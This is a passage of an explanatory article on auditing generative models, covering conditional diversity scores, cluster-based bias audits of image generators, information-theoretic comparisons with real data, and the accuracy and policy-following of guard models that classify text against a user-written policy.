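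The embedding has a similar effect. If it places requests for phishing emails close to requests for ordinary marketing emails, the score treats them as nearly one class and counts the difference between a scam and an advertisement as variety within that class. Jalali and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of embedding can bias the results. An auditor can at least publish the embedding and bandwidth and check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices. A written list of harms is easier to dispute because anyone can read its definitions.

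### How well do the conditional scores work?

The most convincing test used Stable Diffusion XL pictures of up to ten kinds of animal. One set of prompts did not specify the animal, as in "An animal is drinking from a river", and another set named it. The ordinary Vendi score rose with the number of kinds in both sets. The conditional Vendi score rose clearly when the prompts did not specify the animal, and the variety therefore came from the generator, but it barely changed when the prompts named the animal.

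The evidence from language models is weaker. Jalali and colleagues had Llama 2 write 20,000 short stories at each of four temperatures, covering ten genres with 20 subjects and themes each. They repeated the test with two other models.

| Model | Conditional Vendi at temperature 0.4 | At temperature 1.3 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 45.4 | 49.6 | 9% |
| Gemma 3 | 40.8 | 48.2 | 18% |
| Phi 4 Mini | 41.0 | 51.6 | 26% |

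Conditional RKE also rose for all three models, so both scores moved in the expected direction. But the experiment included no human ratings, and incoherent text could have contributed to the rise. The experiment therefore doesn't show that readers would notice a 9% difference, or that the scores would correctly rank two models at the same temperature.

The scores also need many samples. On a standard collection of captioned photographs, conditional RKE stabilised before 15,000 samples, but conditional Vendi had still not stabilised at 25,000, the most the researchers could feasibly process. Their proof suggests a reason, since its error bound grows with the product of the dimensions of the prompt and output features, which is about 262,000 when each has 512 dimensions.

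Jalali and colleagues therefore also propose a truncated version, which keeps only the largest eigenvalues (10,000 in their experiments) and raises each by the same amount so that they again add up to 1. The truncated score stabilised by about 15,000 samples. For conditional RKE, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

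A generator of test cases can produce samples in such numbers, but rare failures are too hard to collect. If 2% of a target model's replies are harmful, collecting 15,000 harmful ones takes about 750,000 replies. An audit of a narrow topic may need far fewer samples, since the photographs and captions in this test were very varied. The auditor can check how many are enough by recalculating the score on growing samples until it stops changing.

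Developers can also optimise these scores. Jalali and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion XL towards a higher conditional Vendi score while it generated images. This produced a conditional Vendi score of 32.5, compared with 29.9 when steering towards the ordinary Vendi score, without weakening the match between image and prompt. The technique is useful, but a high conditional score is weaker evidence of variety if the developer has steered towards it.

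### Finding the groups afterwards

Auditors can also generate the outputs first, let an algorithm cluster similar ones, and then work out what each cluster has in common. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) did this in *Stable Bias* to study how image generators depict people in different jobs. They didn't want to assign a gender or ethnicity to the people in the pictures, because these people don't exist and appearance doesn't determine anyone's identity.

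They examined Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL·E 2, three systems that were current in early 2023. The audit had four steps:

1. Combine 17 phrases for ethnicity with four for gender, including an unspecified "person", and generate 2,040 portraits from the resulting 68 prompts.
2. Turn each portrait into an embedding that focuses on the person's appearance, and sort the portraits into 24 clusters.
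3. Interpret each cluster by looking at which phrases were most common in its prompts.
4. Generate portraits for 146 professions without mentioning gender or ethnicity, and assign each one to a cluster.

One cluster, whose portraits came mostly from prompts for White men or people of unspecified gender, received 40.1% of the profession portraits. Luccioni and colleagues then divided the professions into five groups by the share of women in each profession's US workforce, and compared that share with the percentage of portraits in clusters associated with the word "woman".

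| Professions | Women in the workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth with the fewest women | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fifth with the most women | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

The comparison with the workforce is only approximate. A cluster counted as associated with women if "woman" was one of its two most common gender phrases, so it could also contain portraits from prompts for non-binary people. The differences between the generators are more reliable, because all three were compared using the same clusters. The generators ranked in the same order in a separate analysis of automatic captions. Among captions that mentioned a gender, the share that mentioned a woman was 38% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20% for DALL·E 2.

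This method avoids labelling individual portraits, but the auditors still chose which kinds of variation to look for when they wrote the 68 prompts. Luccioni and colleagues note that their phrases reflect a North American context. Clusters built from these phrases would probably reveal little about characteristics such as age or religion.

*Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language* (2024) finds ways to group images without preset categories. For each grouping, it measures how unevenly the images are spread across clusters and treats the largest cluster as the direction of the bias. In 72.3% of cases, this direction matched the one people identified, and the estimated strength of the bias differed from human ratings by an average of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. That error rate for direction makes the method better for suggesting biases to investigate than for confirming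 them. *SCALEX* (2025) instead clusters a diffusion model's internal representations, which requires access that an outside auditor may not have.

In a safety audit, clustering is most useful for finding harms missing from the standard list. Reviewers can't read 100,000 conversations, but they can read a few from each cluster and describe any unfamiliar problem. They should also read a random sample, because a rare harm may be hidden in a large cluster of ordinary conversations on the same topic. They can then define any new kind of harm they find and measure its rate with a recogniser.

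### Comparing variety with real data

A set of real examples can also make class labels unnecessary. Fox, Swarup and Adiga (2025), in *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models*, separate three failures using the example of a generator that should produce sports cars and pickup trucks. It may draw unrealistic vehicles, leave out the trucks, or draw nearly the same truck every time. With G for the generated data and R for the real data, their scores are:

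precision cross-entropy = CE(G, R) − H(R)

recall cross-entropy = CE(R, G) − H(R)

recall entropy = H(G) − H(R)

Here H measures how spread out a set is. The cross-entropy CE(G, R) is high when generated items fall where real items are rare, and CE(R, G) is high when real items fall where generated ones are rare. Fox and colleagues estimate these quantities from the distances between each item and its near neighbours, which requires no labels. All three scores are 0 if the generated and real data have the same distribution. Unrealistic vehicles raise precision cross-entropy, missing trucks raise recall cross-entropy, and near-identical trucks lower recall entropy.

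Two experiments on ImageNet generators support this interpretation. When Fox and colleagues increased the guidance scale, which makes images of a class more alike, recall entropy was the only diversity measure that changed much. When they reduced the number of generated classes from 1000 to 100 in steps of 100, recall cross-entropy changed substantially while recall entropy stayed roughly constant.

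In principle, though, recall entropy also falls when whole classes disappear. Removing 900 of 1000 equally common, well-separated classes lowers the entropy by log 10, or about 2.3. A drop in recall entropy doesn't prove that variety has fallen within classes, so an auditor should also check recall cross-entropy.

These scores could help show whether a varied set of test conversations covers the situations that occur in practice, which Bloom's diversity rating does not establish. An auditor could use a sample of real conversations as R and look for those that are far from every test case. Each score is an average over individual items, so the auditor can easily find the conversations that contribute most. The item-level scores can also reveal copying, since a generated item with a very negative precision score may be almost identical to a real one. But the method needs a representative reference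 set and an embedding that captures the relevant differences, and Fox and colleagues' main experiments cover only images.

### Guard models that read a written policy

Auditors still need definitions of harm to measure its rate, but they no longer need to train a recogniser for each set of definitions. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight guard models that classify messages according to a policy the user supplies. An auditor in Singapore and one in France could run the same model on the same replies with different definitions of hate speech. If the rates differed, they could find the replies that the model had classified differently. With a conventional guard model, they would first have to map its labels onto their own.

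#### How accurate are they?

Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was 46.3% accurate on OpenAI's internal test with several policies, and GPT-5 was 43.2% accurate. What these low figures mean depends on the scoring rule. For example, if an answer had to be right under five policies at once, 86% accuracy on each would give about 47% overall. According to TechInformed, OpenAI also warned that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks.

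The smaller model did well compared with other models on RabakBench, the test of Singapore's languages. Chua and colleagues report an average F1 of 81.7% for separating safe from unsafe text, with a low of 76.7% in Tamil. Only Qwen3Guard, which has its own fixed categories, scored higher, at 82.3%. But 76.6% of the examples are unsafe, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 87%. The ranking shows that a policy-reading model can compete with conventional ones, but it doesn't establish that either kind is accurate enough for an audit.

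Long policies have been a problem. In *DynaGuard* (2025), the accuracy of the general-purpose model Qwen3 fell as policies grew from one rule to more than 40. *AdaGuard* (2026) reported 88.4% accuracy for an eight-billion-parameter guard model on policies with 51 to 100 rules. But discriminability depends on naming the right class, and the model named exactly the right set of broken rules in only 77.2% of cases. Its accuracy at detecting violations was 76.8% on DynaBench, which uses a different collection of rules.

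#### Do they follow the policy?

A guard model can be accurate without relying much on the policy, if most policies forbid what it has already learned to flag. *LPG* (2026) describes a good test for this. The researchers took messages that broke a policy and deleted only the rules each message broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". The general-purpose model Qwen3-4B gave that verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained specifically to apply user-defined policies, did so in only 36%.

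DynaGuard was nevertheless the most accurate of the three with the full policy, at 81.7%. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the model that was worst at adapting to a changed policy. DynaGuard's accuracy also fell to 74.2% when the researchers shuffled the rules, though their order shouldn't affect the verdict.

The way a policy is written also affects accuracy. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which covers data leak prevention, tested the same policy content in two formats on 927 prompts. Accuracy was 96.8% with prose and 90.7% with a structured JSON list. The real gap may be smaller, because the published detection and false-alarm rates for the JSON version imply an accuracy of at least 92.7%. With a one-line instruction, accuracy was only 64.6%.

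Guard models for images also have difficulty when the policy changes. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) includes cases where changing the policy reverses the correct decision for the same image. One existing guard model scored 62.5 out of 100 on one group of policies and 39.5 on another. Good results with one policy are therefore not enough to justify using a model with a new one.

An auditor should remeasure the guard model's hit rate and false-alarm rate for each policy, using replies that people have labelled under that policy. Deleting one rule at a time is an additional check that takes little extra effort. Suppose the model flags 40 of 100 replies as insults, and still flags 30 of them after the auditor deletes the rule against insults. If no other rule covers those 30 replies, the original 40% mostly reflects what the model flags as unsafe regardless of the policy.
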